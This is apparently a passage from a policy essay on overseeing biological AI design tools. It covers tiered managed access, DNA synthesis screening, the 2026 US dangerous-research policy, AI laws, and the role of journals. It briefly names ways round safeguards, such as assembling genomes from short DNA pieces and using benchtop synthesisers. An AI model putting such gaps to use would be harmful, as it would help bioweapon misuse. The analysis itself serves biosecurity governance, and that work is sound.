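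Some developers have promised to evaluate their models voluntarily, in a statement called Responsible AI x Biodesign. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that promises would be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers often lack biosecurity expertise, and there is no standard test. Epoch AI later found that only about 1% of biology-specific models had a documented risk assessment, which supports their doubt.

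After an assessment, the developer has to decide who gets the model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends different rules for four levels of risk. The rules also depend on whether users get the full model or only an API (application programming interface), which lets them send requests to a model on someone else's servers.

| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
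| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general protein or genome model that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a common gene therapy virus to evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
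| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new functional data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Being "identifiable" mostly means having a working email address or phone number and a plausible institution. To show a reason for access, users might also need to join a video call or show official identification, and to have a link to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer would check grant documents or contact someone else at the user's institution.

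The second row would change current practice the most. Its example closely resembles ESM-2. Anyone can download that model, and other researchers have adapted it at least 58 times. Under the framework, each of those researchers would have had to register before getting the weights. Registering is a small burden for one scientist, but requiring it would be a big change for the field because anonymous downloads are normal.

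An API can make a model easier to use as well as safer. Many biologists can't run a large model themselves, so it helps that the host supplies the computing power. The host can also watch for unusual patterns of use, such as a user of a general tool who starts asking for designs related to a high-risk pathogen. For people who download the full model, Carter and Butchello suggest licences that limit sharing, but a licence won't stop someone willing to start an outbreak.

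The framework is informed advice, based on six case-study interviews, 15 further interviews and a workshop. Nobody has shown that it reduces misuse. Developers can choose whether to follow it, and without a full risk assessment they would rate their own tools.

### When a design becomes DNA

Someone who wants to use a dangerous design usually has to turn it into physical material, often by ordering DNA. In DNA synthesis screening, companies check who the customer is and compare the ordered sequence with known ones. More than 40 companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol.

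The great advantage of this check is that a DNA order has to pass it wherever the design came from, even if the customer used an open model, a stolen one or a model from a company that has never spoken to an editor. For the most worrying orders, DNA companies often go further than the highest level of the managed-access framework and ask for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer.

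But people can get around DNA screening. It relies on similarity to known sequences, and although a fix for one weakness came out of the Microsoft-led study, companies may need more fixes as AI design tools improve. Bloomfield and colleagues warned in 2024 that a skilled person could assemble a viral genome from short pieces of DNA, which laboratories around the world make routinely. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) adds that benchtop DNA synthesisers are becoming accessible to smaller laboratories. DNA screening also doesn't cover toxic chemicals like those Fabio Urbina's software generated, because making them doesn't require DNA.

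In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that no country legally required DNA companies to screen orders, although a White House directive aimed to stop recipients of federal funding from buying from companies that don't. Some countries may have tightened their rules since then. In the United States, screening relied on voluntary guidance when James Diggans described it to the National Academies workshop in April 2025, and the main US policy on dangerous biology that followed in 2026 does not require it.

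### The law in December 2026

The 2024 US policy on dual-use research was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, but an executive order from President Trump stopped it that month. On July 20, 2026, the government issued a replacement, titled *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other outcomes, and that could have serious consequences for society.

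Research that might produce such an outcome needs several reviews before it can get federal money. The scientist has to declare it, and a committee of at least five people at the institution helps assess the risks. A single government-wide body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

The ban does not cover purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy does apply to proposals that include making or modifying a computer-designed agent. The university group could therefore train its model and post the weights without breaking the rules. If it then sought federal money to build one of the viruses designed with the model, its proposal might need a review or be refused.

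This distinction is reasonable if the danger arises only in the laboratory, but it works badly for an open model, because whoever makes the virus may have no connection with the group that trained the model and may not need federal money. The policy also requires the White House science office to convene officials to monitor AI in biology. Monitoring could lead to rules later, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't ban using AI in hazardous projects.

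Several other parts remain unsettled:

- Funding agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions, and institutions have until January 16, 2027, to set up their committees. There appears to be no published agency guidance yet.
- Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the wording is too vague, according to CITI Program's fellow observer of the policy, SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).
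- The policy describes in two different ways which institutions need a committee, as CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out.
- Research without federal funding is mostly outside the policy. The executive order required a separate strategy for it by November 1, 2025, a deadline that the government missed, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*. The July policy says only that officials will explore further measures and that a complete ban would need legislation.

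Laws on frontier AI don't fill the gap, because they probably don't cover most specialised biological models. The EU's AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models, which it defines as able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only designs proteins is unlikely to fit that definition, and the Act exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, far more than ESM3 used. Both laws are relevant to a system like Claude, which can do some protein design.

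### Whether earlier is better

An early check can prevent a dangerous model from existing, which no later check can do, but reviewers have less information at that stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 proposals would lead to a concerning model, and that reviewers flag half of those and 5% of the harmless ones. They would flag about 55 proposals, only 5 of which would lead to a concerning model. If evaluators instead tested the finished models, and caught 80% of the concerning ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, they would flag about 18 models, 8 of which would be concerning.

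Funders also know less about the work than the people doing it. Girish Patangay told the National Academies workshop that funders could help most by giving researchers training and tools to assess the risks of their own work. But Michael Imperiale said researchers tend to be optimistic about their work and often unaware of its dangers. The July policy relies heavily on what scientists declare, though the review body may audit up to a quarter of declarations of no concern.

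Even a perfect assessment can go out of date. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that later developments can make low-risk information high-risk. A funder who approved the university group's model in 2024 couldn't have known which AI agents would be able to operate it in 2026.

A more serious problem is that the same developers escape several checks at once. Imperiale's "Swiss cheese" approach works best when the holes in each layer are in different places. Suppose that funders, universities and journals each see 80% of concerning work and stop half of what they see. If the work each one misses is unrelated to what the others miss, 21.6% gets past all three, compared with 30% if they all miss the same work.

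Improving the checks makes this difference much larger. If each check stopped 90% of what reached it, 2.2% would get through in the first case and just over 20% in the second. The second case is probably closer to reality, because an academic with a grant goes through all three checks, while a company that funds itself and posts its own weights may go through none.

A law that applied regardless of funding would close part of this gap. Of the 59 publications on biological models that Bloomfield and colleagues examined in 2024, 58% had an author in the United States, as did the publications behind 18 of the 20 models that used the most computing power. US rules could therefore have applied to many of the leading developers at that time, but not to the Chinese companies that later rebuilt AlphaFold 3. Patangay also noted that computational work is easier to move to another country than laboratory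 work.

Cost is a problem for managed access in particular. Carter and Butchello warn that even the simple registration they suggest for level 2 could be hard to maintain at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. They want funders to provide free or cheap computing for developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms. Jennifer Gibson thought the technical side would be relatively easy and deciding who should be responsible would be harder.

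I think the best time for a thorough check is after training ends and before the developers release the weights. At that point evaluators can test the model, and only the developers have a copy. Funders can prepare for this by making an evaluation and a release plan conditions of the grant. They would then have to predict much less than if they had to judge the model from a proposal.

### What this leaves for journals

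Journals can't run most of these checks, but they can give authors a reason to go through them. Zhang's plan for national oversight puts safeguards on communicating research in the last of three phases, because those safeguards depend on systems set up earlier. That order is one researcher's judgement, but it fits the problems editors have had when they were the first to assess a model.

An editor could ask for proof of an earlier assessment by a funder, a university or an independent evaluator. Journals could start from the July policy, which says that authors asked to identify covered research in their cover letters must also describe their precautions, any limits their funding placed on information, and the status of the institutional review. A purely computational paper may not have had such a review, so journals would need to ask separately who tested the model and whether its weights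 are still private.

Journals could also accept managed access as adequate sharing. Carter and Butchello suggest that the code alone may be enough to judge a developer's contribution for publication. I think code isn't enough when a paper's main claim is that a trained model is accurate, since a referee can't verify that without running the model. Referees could test the model through an API without getting the weights, and the framework treats peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access. Yassif told the workshop that managed access would have to match journals' policies to work in practice.

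Finally, editors could refer doubtful cases to someone with more expertise. The policy says that journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, but gives them nowhere to send a difficult paper, so each journal has to find its own experts. The new government-wide body reviews research seeking federal funding, and the White House group only monitors developments. Participants in the National Academies workshop suggested an advisory group, perhaps within the executive branch, that could give consistent answers about particular cases.

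| Check | When it acts | What it covers | Can it test the model? | Can a decision be reversed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funder review | Before the project starts | Projects whose funders choose or have to review them | No, only the plan | Yes, until the work produces something that spreads |
| Institutional review | Before and during the project | Mainly laboratory work, with some institutions adding computational work | Rarely | Yes, while the institution controls the work |
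| Biosecurity Data Levels (proposed) | Before training | New sensitive data, mostly on viruses | No, only the data | A refusal can be, but shared data may leave copies |
| Compulsory evaluation (proposed) | After training, before release | A narrow class of advanced models, whoever funds them | Yes | A restriction can be, but an open release can't |
| Managed access | From release onwards | Models whose developers adopt it | Yes, and the host of an API can monitor use | API access can be, but downloaded weights can't |
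| Publication-stage review | After the work is finished | Papers sent to outlets that screen for misuse | Rarely | A refusal can be, but publication can't |
| DNA synthesis screening | When somebody orders DNA | Orders to companies that screen, whatever model the customer used | No, only the sequence and customer | A refusal can be, but delivered DNA is hard to recover |
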